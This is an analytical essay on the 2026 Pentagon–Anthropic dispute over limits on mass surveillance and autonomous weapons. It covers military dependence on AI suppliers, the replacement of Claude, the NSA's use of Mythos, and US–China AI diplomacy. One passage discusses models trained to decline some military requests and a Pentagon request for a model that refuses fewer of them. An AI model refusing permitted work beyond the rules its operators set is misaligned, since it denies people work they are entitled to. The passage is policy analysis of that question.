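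The government has not acted consistently with its fears. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Mythos in April and still testing it in August. The 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products ended at the start of September, though Claude had proved difficult to remove.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His opinion is poor evidence about the terms because he was criticizing a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss.

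*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contracts, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decisions and "warfighting". Each agreement also provides for the company and the Pentagon to share data with each other. Anthropic had therefore agreed to much the same military work as its competitors, and its dispute was over two particular uses.

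The documents include a contract for OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. By September the government had not produced the equivalent contracts for the other companies, so a full comparison is not yet possible.

The terms for GenAI.mil are easier to infer. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to accept "all lawful uses" to join the platform. Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT are all on it, so Google, xAI and OpenAI have presumably accepted the clause, unless the Pentagon gave them better terms than it offered Anthropic. Their acceptance would fit Hegseth's remark about vendors who never raised such concerns. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and Google itself had left Project Maven after a staff revolt.

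The Intercept's records also contain a request for a model that refuses fewer requests. A usage clause can't produce such a model, because the clause governs what the Pentagon may ask for, while the model's response depends largely on how the company trained it. A company could accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that declines some military requests. If it kept a strict usage policy but delivered a model that declines almost nothing, compliance with the policy would depend on the customer's good faith. Pentagon officials who want fewer refusals therefore have to negotiate over training as well as contract terms.

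### What Congress has done

Congress could settle the argument over both limits by writing them into law. Even under an "any lawful use" clause, a statute against AI-enabled mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's usage policy by buying from another company.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 leaves the Pentagon to write its own standards for AI, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that the Pentagon couldn't change on its own.

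Lin showed from the committee report, which discusses counterfeit parts and malicious code, that Congress wasn't considering usage policies when it passed Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless read the 2018 law broadly enough to cover a company that refused a contract term. If that reading stands, the Pentagon can treat some safety terms as security risks until Congress changes the law.

### How much China mattered

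Fear of China is hard to find in the record. Lin reprints the posts by Trump and Hegseth in full, and neither post mentions China or a race in AI. Both men argue that the president and his appointees should decide how the military fights, and they attack Anthropic's politics, with Trump calling it a "radical left, woke company". The passages Lin quotes from Michael's memorandum are about sabotage, unreliable software and hostile publicity. Michael came closest to the race argument in an email to Amodei, where he referred to "the threat environment" while asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

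The urgency that affected the dispute came from a war already under way. Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology "during a time of active military operations", and in April the D.C. Circuit cited the war as a reason not to interfere. Troops in combat are a more persuasive reason for haste than China's possible progress, so officials didn't need to cite China.

Lin's order mentions China only in connection with a precedent involving Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. Hesai had challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company, and in August the D.C. Circuit faulted the Pentagon for not notifying the company first. Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic's designation differently.

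On Anthropic's side, Amodei warned in his January essay of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. His point can also be used against the race argument, because if the United States wants to stay ahead of China to protect a free society, using AI for mass surveillance at home would defeat that purpose.

The argument about racing China may have had more influence before the dispute, by encouraging the Pentagon to put a frontier model on its classified networks before it had a second supplier. Once the dispute began, the public arguments were mostly about authority and politics, while the lawyers relied more on arguments about reliability and trust.

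### Whether other suppliers made refusal cheap

In the earlier bargaining example, a government that needs six months to replace a supplier should usually accept the supplier's terms. Trump and Hegseth both allowed six months to replace Anthropic but still refused its terms. Hegseth said this was because he had other vendors to choose from. OpenAI signed a contract quickly, but no model was ready to replace Claude on classified networks.

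The government could refuse Anthropic's terms with little harm to itself mainly because it would not lose the model immediately. The example assumes that the government goes without the model until it finds a replacement. But Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Amodei had already offered to help with the transition. In the example, the government loses 12 units by going six months without the model and 5 by accepting the terms. If the supplier keeps working throughout, the loss of 12 falls to almost nothing and refusing becomes the better choice. A supplier that can't or won't withdraw its product therefore has little bargaining power, even if it is hard to replace.

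The Pentagon still seems to have expected some loss. Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. Neither would have been worth the trouble if other vendors' models had been just as good. The outcome also fits the exception in the example, in which the government finds the terms intolerable and rejects them even if it loses a lot by doing so. Hegseth's language about vetoes suggests that he found Anthropic's terms intolerable. A single case can't show which explanation is right, but this one is consistent with the prediction that being hard to replace does little to protect a supplier's safety terms.

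Refusing looked far more expensive for Anthropic. The company estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it to express doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. But the growth suggests that Anthropic had enough commercial business to survive a dispute with the government. A smaller company that relied mainly on defense contracts would probably have had to sign.

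## How far the Pentagon depends on private AI firms

Governments seldom try to drop an AI supplier they rely on, so estimates of what they would lose by doing so are usually guesses. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to drop Anthropic. In February one official said there would have to be "an orderly replacement" for Anthropic (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). A day later, a senior Pentagon official predicted that disentangling the company would be an "enormous pain" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

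The removal is an imperfect test of dependence because Anthropic kept Claude running during the changeover. It shows roughly how long replacement took, but not what a sudden cutoff would have done.

### Removing Claude from military systems

Early reports suggested that replacing Claude would be slow. American forces reportedly kept using it in the war in Iran after the ban (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use there (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Some users warned that the full replacement could take much longer, as the title of Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) indicates.

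Many of those users didn't want to switch. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told reporters they thought Claude was better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the change, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended, according to Air Force Times (2026). That makes the 18-month warning hard to interpret, because people who dislike an order have a reason to describe it as difficult.

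A defense official told Defense One (2026) that the military had spent hundreds of hours training Claude, and that a command that had put its combat data through the model would get better results from it than from one it had not used before. Hundreds of hours isn't much for an organization of three million people, since ten people can do 400 hours of work in a week. The work would be harder to repeat if it needed data from live operations or the time of a few experts. The same official said that Central Command had many AI tools and that the change would not affect operations.

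Users also had to learn the new model's faults. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check twice. A specialist in automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, told Scientific American that people might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This risk is greatest for the most experienced users, and it can't be measured by counting how many systems have moved to a new model.

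The Pentagon replaced Claude sooner than the pessimists expected. By March 20 a Marine Corps colonel had said that his service would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On May 1, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In September Emil Michael said that the move was about 90% complete on classified systems and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 11 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's models with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced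 Anthropic’s AI*).

Both men have an interest in saying this, since Michael led the failed negotiations and Sankar's company sells the software in which the models run. Two weeks after Sankar's interview, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement, and that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the reports they cite for that struggle date from March. Michael's figure is newer and more specific, so it is probably about right for the systems he was describing.

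There is less evidence on whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's setup, which didn't let users build agents or use AI in their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude itself. It does suggest that a model people use only through a chat window is fairly easy to replace, because nothing else has been built around it.

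So the Pentagon did depend on Anthropic for classified work in February 2026, but the dependence lasted months rather than years.

### The order to contractors

The ban also covered Anthropic products inside contractors' military systems, which were harder to find. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of these products by August 1 and remove them all by September 1, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A contractor may not know that it uses Claude, because a program it bought may include a component, licensed from another company, that sends requests to Anthropic. Compiling an accurate list is therefore a large job in itself.

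The government caused much of the delay itself. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* revealed the chief information officer's first memo, which set a limit of 180 days from March 6. On April 2 she issued a nearly identical memo, which restarted the count and moved the deadline to September 29. The Air Force took until May 21 to write its own order, which was less than a page long. When the laboratory sent its July notice, 98 of the 180 days had passed, though some contractors had heard earlier. Because the Pentagon was so slow to pass on the order, it looks more dependent on its supplier than the technology alone would make it.

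*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that within about a month, the Air Force told contractors they could disregard the instructions for now. It says the original letter went to many of the country's biggest military contractors and warned that all their Pentagon business was at risk, but it gives no reason for the reversal. Perhaps the contractors convinced the Air Force that the deadline was impossible, or perhaps lawyers wanted to wait for the courts, which had not yet ruled on the two designations. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the Pentagon depends on private AI firms.

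Michael's 90% figure referred to the military's own classified systems, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic software remained in contractors' products in September. That amount is unknown, possibly even to the Pentagon.

### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency provides the best evidence that one of Anthropic's products was hard to replace. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the agency was allowed to use Mythos despite the ban. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model. The agency was also testing Mythos against foreign networks, and a recently departed senior official said that shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

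The phrase comes from arguments about nuclear weapons and expresses the race argument, that a rival will keep its weapon while we give up ours. Here, unusually, an official used it to defend access to a supplier that the government had declared a danger. In June, Michael himself had named Mythos as one of the "cyber weapons" whose release concerned him, according to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Someone who thinks a model is that powerful has reason both to restrict it and to want access to it.

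The exemption did not fully protect the NSA from the ban. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to a version called Mythos 5 in June because of the dispute. There is no public account of how this affected the agency's work, and the NSA has not published results showing that other models did worse. The evidence for dependence is what officials have said, and officials tend to describe a tool they want to keep as irreplaceable.

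Even if they were right in the summer, that may not last. The House committees reported that a Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within about five months, and OpenAI or Google could presumably do the same. A lead of a few months still matters in this kind of work, because a flaw is useful only until the other side finds it too.

### One firm, a few firms and the owner of the platform

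After the changeover, the Pentagon no longer depended on a single company for most of its classified work. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said people building applications choose among them. Officers were also looking at smaller suppliers, and by April generals and combatant commanders were calling startups, according to *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

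The Pentagon still depends on a few companies as a group. As a hypothetical example, suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. A buyer with one supplier has a 10% chance of losing its models, while a buyer with three that fail independently has a 0.1% chance of losing them all. If there is also a 2% chance of an event that stops all three, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off everyone's chips, the second buyer's risk rises to about 2.1%. A fourth supplier exposed to the same event would barely reduce that risk.

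Agreement among the companies would have a similar effect. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, the three other companies were still negotiating their own terms and debating them internally, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). He could refuse Anthropic's terms partly because these competitors were willing to accept his. If all three had insisted on the same two limits, he could not have pointed to other vendors that never raised such concerns.

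Palantir would be harder for the Pentagon to replace than a company that supplies an AI model. Taxpayers paid to develop its platform, the Maven Smart System, but Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the American military and its allies. Maven holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and the AI tools that turn the data into targeting recommendations. Claude was one of those tools. The Pentagon could replace it with ChatGPT and officers would keep the same maps, data and procedures, but they would lose all of these without Maven.

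The government may have full legal rights to its sensor records without owning the platform that holds them. Moving the records could still take months, because another company's software would have to reproduce the links between a radar track, a photograph and a proposed target. Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to have estimated how long the move would take. Replacing one component of Maven took months, so replacing the whole system would presumably take longer.

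Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person using AI can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar has an interest in selling the software, so his figure deserves some suspicion, and it doesn't show whether the plans are as good. But even if the true saving is only a tenth of what he claimed, a headquarters that lost Maven during a war would need hundreds of hours of staff time to replace each four-hour session.

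He also said that the ability to switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. That makes sense, because a platform that connects models is more valuable when the models are easier to replace. Switching from Claude to several other models reduced the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic but may have increased its dependence on Palantir.

Unlike Anthropic, Palantir probably won't ask for limits on autonomous weapons, since Sankar blames much of the fear of AI on what he calls a "doomsday cult". Palantir is more likely to charge a high price. The earlier bargaining example suggests that fear of losing the lead to China helps a sole supplier charge more.

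### Why the Pentagon depends on companies

Toh and Mullins blame the government's own choices for its reliance on private firms, while officials who cite China tend to say the race forces them into it. Toh and Mullins say the government spent decades outsourcing technology development because it expected commercial competition to deliver innovation faster and more cheaply. When defense budgets fell after the Cold War, the industry merged into a few dominant firms, competition dwindled, and costs did not fall.

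Fear of losing a race can't have been the main reason for outsourcing, because outsourcing accelerated into the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and China was not yet a serious military rival. Civilian agencies, which don't compete with China's military, have also bought AI from the same companies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, used Claude in 2025.

Outsourcing explains little of the Pentagon's dependence on private firms for frontier models, because the government never had the ability to build them. Training such a model takes enormous numbers of chips, and the developer must pay again for the next generation. A company can spread that cost over millions of customers, while a government laboratory would have only one customer.

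The Pentagon's dependence on private AI firms seems to come less from decades of outsourcing than from the cost of training language models and the fact that most people who know how to train them work in industry. China kept its large state-owned defense firms, yet the PLA also gets its language models from commercial companies.

The government paid for Maven and could have bargained for much broader rights to it, so cost doesn't explain who owns the platform. Toh and Mullins have the better explanation, since the Pentagon was used to buying finished products and had little reason to ask for the means to maintain one itself.

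Neither account explains why classified networks had only one frontier model in early 2026, when several companies were selling them. Haste may have played a part, since Anthropic's model was available there first and a buyer in a hurry would have taken it. But a buyer that was really afraid of falling behind would also have wanted a backup. Michael told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the chosen company might have fallen behind its competitors. Slow approvals probably mattered as much as haste. If each new model needs months of work before it can run on a secret network, the first one there will be the only one for some time.

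The race argument looks more like an excuse for the Pentagon's dependence than the cause of it. It may still prolong that dependence, because officials who expect a war soon will put off any fix that takes years.

### Remedies and what they cost in time

Adding suppliers is the quickest remedy. The Pentagon signed with seven companies in nine weeks and moved most classified work in a little over six months. Each additional model creates continuing work, though, because someone must test it and users must learn its faults. If three companies each released a new model every three months, testers would have to examine twelve a year, each within Hegseth's 30-day limit. The four-day Gemini update does not show how long it takes to bring in a new supplier.

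Hegseth's January order to buy modular systems would make suppliers easier to replace. A published interface lets another company's component fit, but the buyer may also need the legal right to change the system. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it intellectual-property rights before it can upgrade military AI, with or without their help. The department published a guide to acquiring such rights in August 2025, and within five months it was in a dispute with Anthropic. The guide helps with new contracts, but for systems the military already rents, officials must either renegotiate with a supplier who knows they need the product or wait for the contract to end.

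Open-weight models would protect the Pentagon from a supplier's withdrawal, as they protect the PLA. Copying a model takes hours, but security approval can take months, as it does for other software. The NSA might also find an open-weight model useless against foreign networks if it trails the best closed models.

Open weights would also weaken whatever protection a company's usage policy provides, since the customer can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Any limits on its use would then have to come from Congress, the courts or the Pentagon itself.

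Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, above all the data systems. They don't propose ending commercial purchases, and they accept that the work would be inefficient at first and expensive up front. They give no timetable, but rebuilding would take years at best, and recruiting could be difficult. Tech Force, a federal hiring program that set out in 2025 to recruit 1,000 technologists, had brought in 10 by May 2026, according to a Nextgov headline.

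Parts of the changeover from one model to another could go faster. A small government team could keep its own copy of the data in a form that other software can read, along with the tests and worked examples that staff used to adapt Claude. The next changeover could then start from those files. This would also reduce dependence on Palantir more than the other remedies would, because using more models or open weights wouldn't change who owns Maven. It wouldn't require the Pentagon to train a frontier model or slow down anything already in use, so even an official who expects a war in 2027 should support it.

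### Whether fear protected Anthropic

The bargaining example predicted that fear of falling behind would strengthen a supplier the government couldn't quickly replace, but would do much less for its safety terms. The ban reached different parts of the Pentagon's work, and they varied in how easily they could do without Anthropic:

| Use | Substitute at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Gemini, already installed | Claude never joined |
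| Maven | No other model ready on classified networks | Claude stayed during the changeover, then others replaced it |
| Contractors' software | Varied and often unknown | The Air Force ordered removal, then suspended the order |
| NSA cyber work | Apparently none as good | Use continued, with some loss of access |

Anthropic's products lasted longest where they were hardest to replace, as we would expect from the example. But the NSA's case is the only one with a public record of anyone citing the race with rivals as the reason to keep them. An office that depends on software will resist losing it whether or not it fears China. The NSA also needed Mythos to patch the Pentagon's systems, which would also be worth doing to keep out criminals.

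Anthropic benefited even less from the fear of losing the lead to China. While the NSA was using Mythos, the Justice Department was defending both designations in court, and the appeals court upheld one of them in September, as Reuters reported. That month a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned. Officials went ahead with the removal knowing that it would hurt. The official who foresaw an "enormous pain" in February had also said that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price".

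Because Anthropic kept supplying the NSA, the government could exempt the model it needed from the ban and go on punishing its maker.

The terms on which the NSA uses Mythos do not appear to be public, and they could change this assessment. If the agency accepted Anthropic's rule against mass surveillance of Americans in order to keep the model, then dependence did protect a safety term. That rule matters more at the NSA than almost anywhere else in the Pentagon, because the agency collects communications.

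## The China argument against slowing down and against agreements between states

Anthropic's limits bound only its own customers, so officials could object that China faced no similar limits. An agreement between governments could bind both countries. The United States and China have had several chances to sign one since 2023, and their choices are a rough test of whether fear of a rival prevents restraint.

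### Declarations the two powers did not sign

In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. A nonbinding, 20-point declaration called for human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, and training for the people who use military AI, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). About a third of the countries signed, but the United States and China opted out, Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Later that month, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements. The 2024 summit in Seoul had received more than 60, and the 2023 summit in The Hague more than 50.

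At A Coruña, Dutch defense minister Ruben Brekelmans described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. He said governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries accepted none. This is the most reasonable form of the race argument, but it does not explain who signed the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The list of signatories, which has grown to 45 countries, includes the Netherlands, Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and South Korea, Japan and Pakistan, which all have dangerous neighbors. Most of the principles describe what a competent army would do anyway, so signing required little change from these countries and would have required little from the United States.

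The American record supports the same conclusion. The United States endorsed the 2023 document along with China, and the 2024 document without China, even though American officials already feared losing ground to China by then. By 2026 the country had a different administration, which seems a better explanation for the change in its position than greater fear. Delegates also told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

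The same two countries were missing from broader statements later in the year. In September, 22 countries called for AI to stay under human control and for governments to share information about serious security incidents, according to Executive Digest's *22 países querem inteligência artificial ‘sob controlo humano’* (2026). On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted these weak commitments, although the US government did not.

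Ten days later, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His objection applies to global rules in general and doesn't depend on China having AI.

### What the two governments agreed between themselves

Washington and Beijing have been more willing to make promises to each other. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government offered a way to verify this. The promise probably required neither country to change its plans, but it shows that the rivals can agree on a narrow limit when breaking it would endanger both.

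During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments also agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version says AI (both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a further agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, but found no major breakthroughs in the summit. By November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

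Bessent announced a more ambitious result after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

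The first would cover a single drone strike. The last would let software choose every target in a campaign that a general had approved. According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but its account describes no specific mechanism. Udinmwen (2026) also noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

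Even the loosest version is striking because in February the administration cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop a limit on software that kills without a human decision. The two positions are compatible if officials meant what they said about authority, since a president can accept a limit from Xi that he would not accept from a supplier. But officials can no longer easily argue that any such limit would hand China the lead. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called for American companies to stay ahead.

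| Date | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Principles from The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2024 | Principles from Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons use | Agreed | Agreed |
| February 2026 | Principles from A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
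| November 2026 | Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major operations | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent |

In 2026 the United States and China each made promises only when the other did too, as a state would if it feared limiting itself alone. Supporters of the race argument could cite this as evidence. But there is no public sign that either country offered to sign at A Coruña if the other would, which is the obvious offer for a government worried only about its rival.

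China has expressed interest in arms control for AI, but the strength of that interest is hard to gauge. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" ones. One of the features it listed for these was that nobody can stop them once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon. China has also set up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries agreed to found in July 2026 (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). The forum's stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and governance of AI, so its founding is little evidence of what weapons China would give up.

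The talks on decision-support systems that the CSET researchers recommended would be more modest. The two militaries could compare how they train officers to question a recommendation, or what they do when two systems give conflicting answers. Neither would have to reveal its software or delay fielding it. An American commander also benefits if a Chinese officer doubts a false warning of attack, so this kind of restraint is worth encouraging even if China promises nothing in return. The new AI dialogue would be a natural place for these talks, though there is no public evidence that the subject is on the agenda.

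### "What about China?"

In 2026 more than 1,300 people who work in AI called for its development to slow down. One reply was "What about China?" This objection depends on three claims: that China would not slow down too, that it could catch up during the slowdown, and that losing the lead would be worse than whatever the slowdown was meant to prevent.

The first is a prediction about Chinese leaders, and it doesn't apply to a slowdown they join. The second depends on how long the slowdown lasts. With a model lead of about six months, the United States would still be ahead after a six-week pause, but probably not after a year-long one. If Chinese companies keep up mainly by copying, a pause would help them catch up more than it would help them pull ahead.

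The third claim gets the least attention. A government might prefer to be second if it thought faulty AI could cause a catastrophe, but it would see no point in waiting if it thought the dangers were minor. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about the China argument, as the two camps did about the hydrogen bomb.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts much of the argument. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wants development to go slowly enough to be safe. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

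The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also takes the American lead to be short but reaches a different conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

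In this version, the short lead is a reason to negotiate. The plan's weakness is that Chinese leaders might see an American pause as a chance to catch up before they sign anything, rather than as evidence of good faith. Nothing in the diplomatic record so far shows which view they would take.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security around its model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies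 rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months.

By his own figures, Anthropic gave up between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. The country as a whole gave up less. If a second American company were a month behind Anthropic, its model would become the best American one, and the national lead would shrink by a month at most. The Pentagon was barely affected, since it had already removed Claude from most of its systems.

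Lifland puts the effect far lower. The group's model suggests that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The gap between six weeks and three days arises because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period before the company uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and suggested that lawmakers require 60 to 90 days. The group estimated what these would do if they applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

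| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a speculative model with wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. They still help show where the disagreement lies. A delay of days would barely reduce a six-month lead, so China is not a good reason to oppose it. But if only American companies observed a five-month delay, they would lose most of the lead, and the objection about China would need an answer.

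The small estimate is also awkward for people who admire Anthropic's decision, because such a short delay achieves little by itself. Its value depends on what the company does with the six weeks. Better security would matter most for the race, since a thief who copied the weights could erase a lead in models almost at once. A delay spent on security may therefore protect the American lead more than it shortens it.

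### Restraint by one side

The general argument against one-sided restraint is that if the United States waits and China does not, the American lead shrinks by the length of the wait. China gives nothing in return, and it has less reason to bargain for restraint it already gets. The argument holds for any limit that actually takes time or gives up a useful weapon, as Lifland concedes in his fallback plan.

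Many limits on military AI would not slow its development. Militaries can carry out the measures in the A Coruña declaration, such as clear chains of command and training, while they develop a system. A phone line between states for handling incidents would not delay any weapon. The Navy's Courtney proposed reviewing office software in 72 hours, which would be faster than the present process. Officials who cite China against all safety measures treat steps like these as the same kind of sacrifice as a year-long moratorium.

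There is also little reason to race for unreliable weapons, because their faults first hurt the side that owns them. Special operators in Somalia were right to disconnect Maven's early software whatever China was doing, and Anthropic's reliability argument against autonomous weapons follows the same reasoning. But this reply is limited because a commander who is losing may accept a weapon that fails one time in five, and a system that works perfectly can still make a war start or spread faster. Self-interest will lead armies to test whether a weapon hits its target, but it gives them less reason to test how an enemy's software will react to it.

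A country can also use part of a lead for caution. If officials would use none of a six-month lead for testing, it is hard to see what purpose the lead serves beyond winning a war that may not come. The United States seems to have a larger lead in integration than in models, so it could run longer tests there even if it kept releasing models at full speed. But it can use each month of the lead only once, and an official who fears that China has a secret equivalent of Maven will not want to use any for testing.

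Both Amodei and the AI Futures Project would try to extend the US lead by slowing China down, which may undermine the talks they also want. Beijing could see a proposal for mutual restraint alongside tighter chip controls as a plan to keep China permanently second. The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the restrictions would test the thaw in relations. The leaders still reached their agreement on human involvement, but it required very little of either side.

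### What verification would have to show

Verification can miss some violations as long as it catches serious ones before they change which country is ahead. Suppose both countries agree to stop building more capable models, China cheats, and inspectors take two months to notice. If each month of cheating gains the cheater a month, an American lead of six months shrinks to four, and the United States can resume building. If the United States cheats instead, China goes from six months behind to eight. Slow inspection is therefore more dangerous for the country that is behind, which is one reason to expect China to be the more demanding party in such a negotiation.

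A limit on training is the easiest to check, because frontier models need enormous numbers of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Inspectors would have to show how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether they are training a new model or running existing ones. The last is the hardest to show, since the same chips can do both. Inspectors would also have to count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the American restrictions of November were partly meant to cover.

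Human control is much harder to verify. On the first day of the war in Iran, American forces averaged about one target every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. A single officer would hardly have had time to read the file, though a human would still have been "involved". An inspector would need to know what the officer saw, how long the decision took, and how often officers rejected what the software proposed. Those records would reveal how a military chooses its targets, so neither country is likely to show them to the other.

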